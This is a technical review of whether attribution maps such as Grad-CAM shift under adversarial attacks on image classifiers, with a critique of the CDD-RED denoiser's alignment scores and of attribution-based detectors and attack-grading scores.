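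Both maps cover the same block of four cells, but the peak has moved one column to the right. The reconstruction therefore looks perfect at a threshold of half the maximum and like a complete failure at 0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 gives an intermediate score of 0.64. Keeping the top quarter of the cells gives 1.00 again, compared with about 0.16 expected by chance.

Real Grad-CAM grids are finer, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet50's grid is 7 by 7. If both maps keep 12 of the 49 cells and have 11 in common, the IoU is 11/13, or about 0.85.

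### What the ImageNet test found

The printed example is an image of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with the target label "shower curtain". Gong and colleagues show the maps produced with plain denoising, Denoised Smoothing and CDD-RED beside the real ones, and judge CDD-RED's the closest. They say the improvement is clearest for the clean image and the true label, which is evidence that CDD-RED erased the attack's effect on this image. Evidence that it recovered the attacker's regions would have to come from the attacked image's map for "shower curtain", and they do not single out any improvement there.

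Gong and colleagues plotted the distribution of each of the four IoU scores across the whole dataset. CDD-RED's scores are concentrated at higher values than those of the other two denoisers. The accompanying text gives no averages, threshold or measure of uncertainty, so it shows which method did best but not by how much.

Sampling error is probably the least important of these gaps. An IoU lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. If the plots cover all 28,000 test images, the standard error of an average is at most 0.003. Retraining the denoisers from a different starting point could change the scores by more than that. The missing threshold matters most, because one denoiser might reproduce the broad shape of a map and another its peak, and which of them scored higher would then depend on the threshold.

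CDD-RED's training loss rewards small pixel errors and matching predictions but does not include attribution maps, so Gong and colleagues did not directly optimise for the better alignment. This makes the alignment result more persuasive than the label results, which are close to what the loss rewards. The alignment is still related to the loss, because Grad-CAM's weights and the loss both depend on a classifier's class scores. One of the five victim models, VGG19, was also the classifier inside the loss. Separate IoU scores for the other four would show how much of the improvement carries over to models that the loss did not use.

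The logits themselves offer a clue. Gong and colleagues measured how far each estimate's logits were from those of the real image:

| Average logit distance (lower is better) | Denoising only | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate to clean image | 47.81 | 37.21 | 37.07 |
| Attacked estimate to attacked image | 115.09 | 150.02 | 78.21 |

CDD-RED and Denoised Smoothing are practically tied on clean estimates, but CDD-RED's distance is about half as large on attacked estimates. If attribution maps simply followed logits, CDD-RED would therefore beat Denoised Smoothing mainly on the attacked image. In the ptarmigan example, CDD-RED's clearest improvement is instead on the clean image. One example can't establish whether maps follow logits, but four averages for each method could.

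It is also unclear whether alignment adds any information beyond label agreement. It does add information beyond pixel error, since plain denoising had the smallest pixel error of the three methods but its maps matched less well than CDD-RED's. But CDD-RED also restored the clean label about twice as often as plain denoising (85.7% against 42.8%), and an image with the wrong label may well have the wrong map too. A fair test would use only the images for which both denoisers restored the label, which, given these percentages, must make up at least 28.5% of the test set, or about 8,000 images. If CDD-RED's maps were still closer on those images, alignment would be measuring something that label agreement doesn't. Otherwise, the IoU plots may only reflect how often each method restored the label.

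### The do-nothing control

An IoU score also needs a baseline, and the natural one is a denoiser that returns the attacked image untouched. Setting $D(x') = x'$ in the definitions gives

$$x_{\text{RED}} = x', \qquad x'_{\text{RED}} = x' - x' + x = x.$$

The "clean estimate" is now the attacked image and the "attacked estimate" is the clean one. For either label, both comparisons are then between the same two maps, those of the real clean image and the real attacked image. The four scores collapse into two baselines, one per label:

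$$b_y = \mathrm{IoU}(x, x', y), \qquad b_{y'} = \mathrm{IoU}(x, x', y').$$

A denoiser that has recovered nothing gets these scores. Gong and colleagues do not report them, although they could have calculated them using only the real maps they already had as references. Readers can compare the real maps for the ptarmigan by eye, but they have no such check for the dataset, where Gong and colleagues rely on earlier papers for the claim that attacks shift the maps noticeably.

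Without the baseline, the same score can mean very different things. One way to correct for it is to compute the share of the possible improvement that a reconstruction achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - b}{1 - b}.$$

With an IoU of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20, the gain is 0.69. With the same IoU and a baseline of 0.70, the gain is 0.17, because most of the apparent agreement was present before denoising.

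The baseline $b$ also limits how well $D$ can score when it removes exactly half of the perturbation. Both estimates are then the same image, $x + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, and the two scores for a given label compare its map with the clean map and with the attacked map. Because $1 - \mathrm{IoU}$ satisfies the triangle inequality, the sum of the two scores cannot exceed $1 + b$. If $b$ is 0.2, their average is at most 0.6, and the failure is easy to see. If $b$ is 0.8, both scores can reach 0.9 even though half of the attack is still in the clean estimate and missing from the attacked one.

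The baseline depends on the model and the attack. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison between clean and attacked images on face photographs, but scored the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They attacked the images with FGSM on a ResNet50. They report $(1-\mathrm{SSIM})/2$. Converted back to SSIM, the average similarity at $\epsilon = 0.01$ was 0.80 for VGG16 and 0.74 for ResNet50. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest they tried, it was still 0.75 for VGG16 but only 0.42 for ResNet50.

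These figures can't be converted to IoU, partly because SSIM also rewards two maps for being dark in the same places. They also include many failed attacks. In the test without preprocessing, VGG16 still recognised about 90% of the faces at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Gong and colleagues collected only successful attacks, which may well move the maps further. Even so, the baseline differs so much between these two common networks that it has to be measured for each one. A changed map also doesn't prove that an attack succeeded, since ResNet50's maps changed at $\epsilon = 0.01$ while its accuracy did not fall.

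In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) go further and include the difference between clean and attacked maps in their definition of an adversarial input. They measure the shift in Grad-CAM maps over whole sets of images. Under such a definition, researchers would routinely report the baseline for any attack dataset.

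To test their denoisers on weaker attacks, Gong and colleagues also added 0%, 20%, 40% and so on of each real perturbation to the clean image, and then examined labels, logits and pixel distances. Computing the attribution maps of these images as well could have given the scores a more useful scale. For example, if the map of the image with 40% of the perturbation already had an IoU of 0.8 with the map of the fully attacked image, a reconstruction that scored 0.8 would have demonstrated no more than a 40% recovery.

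### Matching maps and the attacked region

Even a score well above the baseline would not show where the perturbation is, because the score only compares two maps with each other. If the attacker in the 16-cell example had changed pixels only in the bottom row, both maps could still align perfectly. At a threshold of half the maximum, both mark the four cells in the middle, and neither overlaps the changed pixels.

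This could happen in a real network. Each cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 draws on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, about 77% of the area of a 224 by 224 image. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have more influence, but a bright cell may get some of its value from changes far from it. Grad-CAM then places that cell's score at the centre of its window, wherever the changes were.

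The maps are also too coarse to determine a perturbation. Inside one of the small regions of the input space where VGG16 is linear, the Grad-CAM weights are constant, and each of the map's 196 cells is a linear function of the 150,528 pixel values, apart from the final step that sets negative results to zero. Keeping the map fixed therefore imposes at most 196 linear conditions on the pixels, which leaves at least 150,332 independent directions in which a reconstruction can be wrong without changing its map for that label. This count holds only for small errors, because the regions are small and a whole perturbation crosses many of them. When a reconstruction is already close, its remaining errors are small, and attribution alignment detects almost none of them.

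*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) describes a way to compare an attribution map with the pixels that a perturbation changes. It turns each perturbation into a black-and-white image of the affected regions, using a cut-off of 0.11 in its ImageNet test. It makes a second black-and-white image of the regions that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, marks as important. It then scores the overlap by precision (how much of the perturbed area is important), recall (how much of the important area is perturbed) and a version of IoU for the area outside the important regions.

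According to the paper, recall is high for a perturbation that changes every pixel, even if it is unrelated to the content of the image. If the map marks a quarter of the image, such an attack has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, which is the precision expected by chance. FGSM and PGD, which produced much of Gong and colleagues' data, change nearly every pixel. For these attacks, "the adversary's saliency region" can therefore only mean the region that the model responded to after the attack, as estimated by Grad-CAM. If Grad-CAM makes the same error on the real image and the reconstruction, the two maps will agree even though both are wrong.

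An investigator with access to the victim model doesn't need a reconstruction to obtain this region. The investigator already has the attacked image, and the model's prediction gives the wrong label, so computing $I(x', y')$ takes one forward and one backward pass. Because $x'_{\text{RED}}$ requires the clean image, alignment on the attacked image is useful only in experiments, as a test of the estimated perturbation.

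The denoiser's main contribution to an investigation is $I(x_{\text{RED}}, y)$, an estimate of what the model would have responded to without the attack. The investigator can compare this with the map of the attacked image to see what changed. The scores for the clean estimate matter most for this use. A do-nothing control would show whether the estimated map is any closer to the real clean image's map than the attacked image's map is.

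### A detector that compares maps before and after denoising

Gong and colleagues propose a detector based on that comparison. The victim model $f$ first classifies the incoming image $x$, and Grad-CAM produces a map for the predicted class. The denoiser then processes the image, the model classifies the result, and Grad-CAM produces a map for the new prediction. The detector compares

$$I\big(x, f(x)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad I\big(D(x), f(D(x))\big)$$

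and flags the image if the two maps differ too much. The idea is that denoising should hardly affect the map of a clean image but should undo the shift in an attacked one. Unlike the four alignment scores, this test needs neither the original image nor the true label, so an investigator could run it on an image of unknown origin.

Gong and colleagues call their results preliminary. They drew ROC curves, which plot the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged as the cut-off varies. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. This area was larger for CDD-RED than for the same detector with Denoised Smoothing, but the text gives neither value. They used the same kinds of attack as in the main test set and did not compare CDD-RED with an established detector, although the paper cites one, by Yang and colleagues, that also relies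 on feature attributions.

The maps may add little to detection. Each map explains the class the model predicts at that stage, so if denoising changes the prediction, the detector is comparing maps for two different classes. A simpler detector could ignore the maps and flag any image whose predicted label changes after denoising. Every attack in the test set had succeeded, so restoring the clean label always changes the prediction. The label results therefore imply that this rule would catch at least 85.7% of the attacks with CDD-RED and 86.6% with Denoised Smoothing. An attribution-based detector has to catch more attacks than this rule at the same false-alarm rate, and Gong and colleagues did not make that comparison.

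CDD-RED's better curve may also come from how the two denoisers treat clean images, since they restore almost the same share of labels on attacked ones. In the test with partial perturbations, Denoised Smoothing greatly overestimated how much had been added to the image. A denoiser that removes too much will also alter clean images and their attribution maps, which leads to false alarms. CDD-RED could therefore have a better curve without being any better at finding the regions behind an attack.

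Ordinary noise is another likely source of false alarms. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compares heat maps of natural and altered images by cosine similarity. Its method is labeled Grad-CAM but uses the signs of the loss gradients in a chosen layer. Both Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations made the heat maps deviate. Denoising a grainy photograph may therefore shift its heat map even though nobody attacked it. Gong and colleagues included noisy images when they measured accuracy on mixed inputs, but they don't report how often the detector flags such images.

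An attacker who knows about the denoiser poses a harder problem. In Gong and colleagues' adaptive attack, most images still fooled the model after denoising. If the wrong label is the same before and after denoising, both maps explain the same class and may agree closely, in which case the detector would pass the image as clean. Lorenz and colleagues examined how 16 detectors of unusual inputs handle attacks, and propose a roadmap for such work that starts with attacks on a common dataset and ends with adaptive attacks. The published test of the alignment detector is at the first stage of this roadmap.

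## Whether attribution maps change when an invisible attack succeeds

Researchers disagree on whether a successful attack changes the attribution map, as attribution alignment assumes it does. One group proved that a successful attack must change the maps of the true and target labels by a minimum amount, and several others built detectors based on such a change. Yet researchers who compared the maps of clean and attacked images side by side often saw almost no difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which class each group mapped and how it scaled the maps.

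### A minimum change in the maps

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, measure the change in the maps of both labels at once:

$$D(x,x') = \tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes over all pixels. They proved that for any attack that changes the prediction from $y$ to $y'$,

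$$D(x,x') \ge \tfrac12\big(Z_y(x) - Z_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is half of the true label's lead over the target label on the clean image. It does not depend on the size of the perturbation, so an attacker can't avoid the change by making the attack fainter.

The proof requires completeness, which here means that the values in a class's map add up to that class's logit. Suppose the clean logits are 12 for the true label and 2 for the target. After a successful attack, the target's logit is at least as high as the true label's, so the two logits have changed by a total of at least 10. A sum can't change by more than the total of the absolute changes in its parts, so the absolute changes in the two maps also total at least 10, and $D$ is at least 5.

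With only one label's map, there is no such minimum. The attacker could leave the true label's logit at 12 and raise the target's to 12, and the true label's map would not have to change. The measured size of a change also depends on the norm. A change of 10 spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of only about 0.045.

Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) both meet the completeness condition. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works on networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages to a single linear layer. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its values need not add up to the logit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the maps that Gong and colleagues used.

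The theorem also doesn't specify where the change occurs. In the example, the attack could halve every value in the true label's map, from a total of 12 to 6, and triple every value in the target's, from 2 to 6. If neither map has negative values, this gives $D = 5$, the minimum. But once each map is divided by its own maximum, the attacked maps are identical to the clean ones, so their IoU is 1 at any threshold. A successful attack therefore has to change the maps' values but can leave the regions they highlight unchanged.

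In experiments with small networks, Boopathy and colleagues found a median discrepancy of 9.82 and a median bound of 8.11 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. Moving evidence from one part of a map to another would have raised the discrepancy without changing the logit. The small gap between the discrepancy and the bound suggests that the true label's map mostly lost value and the target label's map mostly gained it, with little movement within either map.

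They also designed attacks to fool the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible. Larger perturbations make this easier, but on a reduced version of ImageNet, perturbation size affected the two-label discrepancy only about a third as strongly as the one-label discrepancy. In their illustrated example, the classifier is fooled into labeling a monkey as a fish. The attack that had to preserve only the monkey map changed the fish map even more than ordinary PGD did.

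Training experiments give further evidence that the second label matters. Boopathy and colleagues penalised networks for changes in their maps, without training them directly to classify attacked images correctly. On MNIST, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, a network trained with the two-label penalty classified 79.0% of 200 attacked images correctly, compared with 12.5% for the one-label penalty. On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network and a limit of 8/255, the figures were 27.0% and 6.5%. The two-label penalty had no clear advantage on a smaller CIFAR-10 network.

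The converse of the theorem is false, because a map can change greatly while the label stays the same. In another test, Boopathy and colleagues looked for perturbations that change the true label's map but keep the prediction. For an ordinary MNIST network, the rank correlation between the original and perturbed maps was 0.80 at a perturbation limit of 0.1, 0.37 at 0.2 and −0.09 at 0.3. Sarpong and Commey explain that the slope of a ReLU network jumps between its linear regions, so a small step into the next region hardly changes the score but can abruptly change a gradient-based map.

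### Detecting attacks from attributions

If attacks change attribution maps, a detector should be able to find the change without seeing the clean image. *ML-LOO* (2019) uses leave-one-out attributions, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. The spread of these scores separates attacked from natural images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

However, whether a high or low spread suggests an attack can depend on the dataset. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in security, sets simple cut-offs on the median absolute deviation of an image's attributions, another measure of spread. It flags MNIST images when the value is above 0.011 and CIFAR-10 images when it is below 0.75.

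The detector *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the incoming image and measures how much the logits and the Integrated Gradients map change. It sets its thresholds from clean images alone. On average, its area under the ROC curve was 14% higher than that of other unsupervised detectors on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet. These averages don't show how much the map contributes, because PASA combines it with the logits. The direction of the effect on the logits again depends on the data. Bhusal and colleagues argue that noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones on simple data like MNIST, but less on complex photographs.

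In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) blacked out the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores and flagged an image as adversarial if its label changed. On MNIST, masking the top 20% of pixels changed the label of 19% of clean images and between 53% and 72% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, masking only the top 0.4% changed the label of 33% of clean images, 71% of PGD images, 95% of DeepFool images and 97% of images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

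These results may not depend on the attribution map. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, so their images tend to end up just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance could undo the attack. Jha and colleagues did not mask the same number of random pixels, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the map. The method also raises a false alarm on one clean photograph in three, which is too many for most uses.

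Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, did run the detector without the map. They overlay an image's Grad-CAM map on the image itself and flag it if the label changes. They combine this with a simple colour adjustment that subtracts the average value of each channel. The results for VGG16 on ImageNet were:

| | Clean images that keep their label | FGSM images flagged | Carlini and Wagner images flagged |
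|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlay at 30% | 78.2% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| Colour adjustment only | 93.7% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Colour adjustment and 10% overlay | 93.7% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The colour adjustment alone did at least as well as the 30% overlay on every measure. Adding a faint overlay to it raised the detection rate for Carlini and Wagner attacks by about six percentage points but caught no more FGSM attacks. The detector works reasonably well, but mostly because adversarial perturbations are fragile, not because the attribution map shifts.

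An attacker may also deliberately preserve the map. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove that the features their method ranks highest will include some of those an attacker changed. The proof holds only when the attacker changes a few features and the model predicts by taking a vote over random subsets of the input.

### Maps that look the same

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, its iterated version BIM, and Carlini and Wagner's method. They then made attribution maps for the class that VGG16 predicted for each image. With every existing attribution method they tried, the maps of the clean and attacked images looked the same. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, similarly show that an image of a red-winged blackbird and its misclassified copy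 have very similar saliency maps.

One of the methods was Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that passes back only positive gradients, and only through active units. Its maps look like a sketch of the image's edges, whichever class they are computed for. Gu and Tresp checked this on photographs containing several kinds of object. The maps for two classes were zero at almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80%. Dividing each map by its maximum for display hides this difference.

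Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's after dividing each by its own total. For classes $k$ and $m$, in one colour channel,

$$\mathrm{Dis}^k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right),$$

where $|s|$ is the sum of the map's values in that channel. Each colour channel gets its own total because a channel that matters much less to one class than to the other could otherwise vanish from the result. A hypothetical channel with four pixels shows the steps:

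| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for $k$ (total 16) | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Map for $m$ (total 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $k$ divided by its total | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| $m$ divided by its total | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $k$ minus $m$, negatives set to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $m$ minus $k$, negatives set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Subtracting the raw values would have assigned all three active pixels to $k$ only because the map for $k$ is stronger overall. Subtracting the scaled values assigns pixel 2 to $k$ and pixels 3 and 4 to $m$.

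With this subtraction, clean and attacked images did get different maps. The map for a clean photograph of a sheepdog highlighted the head, while the maps for the attacked versions highlighted the background and parts of the body. When an attack changed the prediction from vulture to kite, the highlight moved from the bird's head to its wings, but it stayed on the head when the attack failed. Gu and Tresp argue that an ordinary map explains one class's logit, while the prediction depends on which logit is higher. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) similarly objects that a map built on a single logit can miss regions where a perturbation has raised the score of a wrong class.

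The subtraction can also create a shift by itself. Suppose the four-pixel maps belong to a linear model, whose gradients are the same for every image, and an attack changes the prediction from $k$ to $m$. If we compute "$k$ minus $m$" for the clean image and "$m$ minus $k$" for the attacked one, the highlight moves from pixel 2 to pixels 3 and 4, although neither class's map has changed. Computing "$m$ minus $k$" for the clean image as well would separate a change in the maps from a change in the order of subtraction.

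To test whether the new maps mark the pixels behind the error, Gu and Tresp took images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method, ranked the pixels by each map, and altered a growing percentage of them, starting with the highest-ranked. If the error depends on the marked pixels, altering them should restore the correct label. Accuracy recovered more with the subtracted maps than with the others, though it fell again when too many pixels were changed because the object became hard to recognise. This supports the maps as explanations of the wrong decision on the attacked image, whether or not the same pixels were important before the attack.

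### An overlap score that barely moved

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, report results that seem to confirm that attribution maps do not change under attack. They attacked the classifier EfficientNetV2B0 using 189 ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies.

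| | Accuracy | Grad-CAM IoU | SmoothGrad IoU | LIME IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 19.83% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 19.63% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 19.46% | 24.63% |

Nur and Sadat computed the IoU between the top 15% of pixels in each map and an outline of the object, not between the clean and attacked maps. The outline was drawn by the segmentation model SAM and checked by hand. This IoU measures whether the map is on the object, and a map can move a long way and still be on the object. If an object fills 30% of a picture, a map that covers its left half and one that covers its right half both have an IoU of 0.5 with the outline and an IoU of 0 with each other.

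The averages also include images on which the attack failed. The accuracies correspond to 170, 111 and 86 correct answers, so BIM turned a net 84 of the 189 images from right to wrong. If those 84 images account for the whole drop in Grad-CAM's score, their average IoU fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 across all images. That drop is still small, possibly because the attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack on a bird image may well change the predicted class to another bird, and the evidence for both classes could be on the same animal. Nur and Sadat conclude that the scores may not be sensitive enough to detect an attack.

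### Few-pixel attacks and PGD

The type of attack also determines what happens to a map. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared PGD with Pixel Attack, which searches for a few pixels to change strongly, without using gradients. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for both the true class and the wrong class the network predicted after the attack. They made their gradient maps with guided backpropagation.

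| | Few-pixel attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, true class | Changes little | Spreads out around the object |
| Gradient map, wrong class | Moves to the changed pixels | Spreads out around the object |
| Grad-CAM, true class | Changes little | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM, wrong class | Moves towards the changed pixels or away from them | Moves to where the true class's evidence was |

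The last cell helps explain why others saw no change. A researcher who maps the predicted class each time compares the true class's map on the clean image with the wrong class's map on the attacked one. Kotyan and Vargas found that under PGD these two Grad-CAM maps covered the same region, even though the map of each class had changed considerably. Mapping the predicted class may also explain some of what Gu and Tresp saw.

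The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks in the table. Kotyan and Vargas judged the maps by eye and gave no overlap scores. Also, one attack changes few pixels without using gradients, while the other uses gradients to change nearly all of them. Testing an $L_0$ attack that uses gradients would show which difference matters.

### Regions that make an attack cheaper

Besides the perturbation and the map, another way to locate an attack is to measure how much harder it becomes when parts of the image are off limits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021, not the Score-CAM team) do this in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. They divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid. For each set of cells $S$, $\mathrm{cost}(S)$ is the size of the perturbation that the attack needs if it can change only those cells. No attack is possible when $S$ is empty, so they add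 a thin border to the image that the attacker can always change.

Each cell's score is its Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's average contribution over every order in which the players could join. Suppose an image has only two cells, A and B, and the attack requires 10 units with only the border open, 4 with A also open, 8 with B also open, and 3 with both. Opening A reduces the requirement by 6 if A is opened first and by 5 if it is opened second, so its score is 5.5. Opening B reduces it by 2 or 1, so B's score is 1.5. The scores add up to 7, the total reduction.

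Wang and colleagues compared an $L_2$ attack (Carlini and Wagner's) with an $L_\infty$ attack (BIM) on three networks and four datasets. They measured agreement with a continuous version of IoU, which divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The regional scores of the two attacks had an average IoU of 0.68 to 0.76, while the sizes of the perturbations in each region had an average IoU of 0.47 to 0.67. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get about 0.5. The perturbations therefore often agreed hardly more than chance, but the regions that let the attacks succeed with a small perturbation were much the same. On a photograph of a girl, the $L_\infty$ perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, while the regional scores were concentrated on the face. Each average comes from only ten images.

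A second score assigns credit to the pixels of a single perturbation. Wang and colleagues subtract the true label's logit from the target label's, then use Shapley values again to divide the total change in this difference among the altered pixels. In most of their examples, the pixel scores agreed with the regional scores, as on a dog's head and a horse's body. For a potted plant, the pixel scores and the two sets of regional scores all marked different areas.

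The scores can disagree like this because they measure different things. Suppose two regions are equally easy to attack and either one is enough, but the attack puts its whole perturbation in the first. The pixel score gives the first region all the credit. The regional score divides the credit equally, because blocking changes to either region would hinder the attacker only slightly. So even when the model, the clean image and the exact perturbation are known, the attack's location can depend on which score is used.

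The same experiments also help in choosing which class to map. Wang and colleagues grouped perturbed pixels that work together into components, and checked whether each component mainly lowered the true label's score or raised the target's. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, 32% to 44% of the components mainly lowered the true label's score in ordinary networks, compared with 48% to 63% in adversarially trained networks. In the ordinary networks, a map of the true label alone would therefore miss the main effect of more than half the components.

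### Class, method and attack

A claim that the attribution map shifted is meaningful only if it specifies three things, the first of which is the class. The maps for the original and attacked images must be computed for the same label, and the comparison must be made for both the true label and the target label, since an attack can act mainly on either. Mapping whatever label the model predicts mixes a change in the evidence with a change in the label.

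Whether an attribution map appears to change depends partly on how it is scaled and which score is used to compare maps. A CAM map in raw logit units has to change when an attack succeeds, but the same map divided by its maximum may not. A score that measures overlap with the object's outline can miss a large shift in the map. Results also don't carry over from attacks that change a few pixels to PGD, or from untargeted attacks to targeted ones. Images on which the attack failed need to be averaged separately.

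Gong and colleagues hold each label fixed when computing their four IoU scores, but their published distributions combine results from FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. A denoiser could therefore look best on whichever attack changed the maps least, and the combined results would not show this.

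## Grading attacks by how well they match a saliency map

Researchers also use saliency maps to grade attacks. In 2018, two groups assumed the map was correct and scored each perturbation by how much of it fell on the pixels the map ranked highest. Researchers still use one of these scores to measure how "explainable" an attack is. Both scores differ between attacks, but much of the difference comes from how each attacker limits the perturbation. A score also means little unless the size of the marked region is known.

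### The adversarial saliency map

The map behind both scores began as a tool for attackers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the adversarial saliency map in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) to decide which pixels an attack should change. For a target label $t$, pixel $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} > 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

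A pixel scores above zero only if raising its value would both increase the target label's logit and reduce the sum of the other logits. Slopes of 3 for the target and −2 for the others give a score of 6, while slopes of 3 and 2 give zero. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a 97% success rate with changes to only 4.02% of the input values, so the map does find pixels that an attacker can use.

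According to the survey, Carlini and Wagner's version uses softmax probabilities instead of logits. The map then reduces to an ordinary gradient. Because the probabilities sum to 1, their slopes sum to zero, so the combined slope of the other classes is minus the slope of the target. The score is therefore the square of the target's slope where that slope is positive, and zero elsewhere.

This formula is for attacks that raise pixel values. A pixel with slopes of −3 and 2 scores zero, even though lowering it would help the attacker as much as raising a pixel with slopes of 3 and −2. That score is fine for choosing pixels to raise, but it is a flaw when the map is used to grade FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's attack, which change pixels in both directions.

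### Adversarial Saliency Efficiency

Yu, Dong and Chen (2018), in *ASP*, wanted to measure how precisely an attack is aimed. They found the usual statistics unhelpful, because FGSM changed the most pixels by the largest amount and still succeeded least often. Their alternative, Adversarial Saliency Efficiency (ASE), takes the $N$ pixels with the highest adversarial saliency and asks how much of the perturbation falls on them. As they describe it in words, this is

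$$\text{ASE} = \frac{\sum_{i\in \text{top } N} |\delta_i|}{\sum_j |\delta_j|},$$

with $N = 50$ for MNIST and $N = 100$ for CIFAR-10. The results below appear to be for MNIST.

| | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 92.4% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Share of pixels changed | 71.85% | 63.78% | 65.92% |
| Total change, relative to the sum of pixel values | 20.63% | 13.64% | 3.41% |
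| ASE | 5.6% | 10.1% | 17.9% |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 50 pixels chosen at random would hold 6.4% of a perturbation on average. On this reading, FGSM scored slightly below chance, BIM scored 1.6 times chance and DeepFool scored 2.8 times chance.

The comparison with chance depends on how the formula is read. The printed version multiplies each change by the map's value at that pixel, which would make the result depend on the map's scale. The printed map also lacks the absolute value, so all of its non-zero entries are negative and the "highest" ones would be the wrong pixels. If Yu and colleagues did weight the changes, 6.4% is not the chance level and only the ranking of the three attacks can be used.

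The number of pixels each attack changes can explain the ranking, regardless of how well the attack targets vulnerable pixels. FGSM changes pixels by about the same amount each, and here it changed 71.85% of the 784 pixels, or about 563. Even if these had included all 50 of the most vulnerable pixels, its ASE would have been 50/563, or 8.9%, still below DeepFool's 17.9%. Its actual score of 5.6% corresponds to changing about 32 of those 50 pixels, compared with 36 expected by chance.

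Yu and colleagues argue that FGSM succeeds less often because its ASE is low. But BIM and DeepFool succeeded equally often despite very different ASE scores. FGSM also takes only one step, unlike the other two, which could explain its lower success rate just as well.

The attack that Yu and colleagues built on the map is a stronger argument for it. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, they used linear regression to learn a typical adversarial saliency map. They then changed the highest-ranked pixels in new images without computing any gradients for those images. In a tuning test, changing 21.7% of the pixels reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.4%. This tests the map by its effect on the classifier, but without a comparison that changes the same number of random pixels, it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the ranking.

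### The interpretability score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, proposed the score that later papers adopted, along with a new attack called StrAttack. The attack divides the image into groups of neighbouring pixels, 13 by 13 on ImageNet, and adds a penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

$$g(\delta) = \sum_{G} \|\delta_G\|_2.$$

Carlini and Wagner's attack penalises the squares of the changes, and the square of a very small number is negligible, so the attack makes tiny changes almost everywhere. StrAttack's group penalty isn't squared, so even a small change to a group increases the penalty noticeably, and the optimiser leaves most groups untouched. With randomly chosen target labels on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about 263,000 of the roughly 268,000 values in each image, while StrAttack changed about 52,000. However, StrAttack's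 perturbation had a larger $\ell_2$ norm, 1.06 compared with 0.68.

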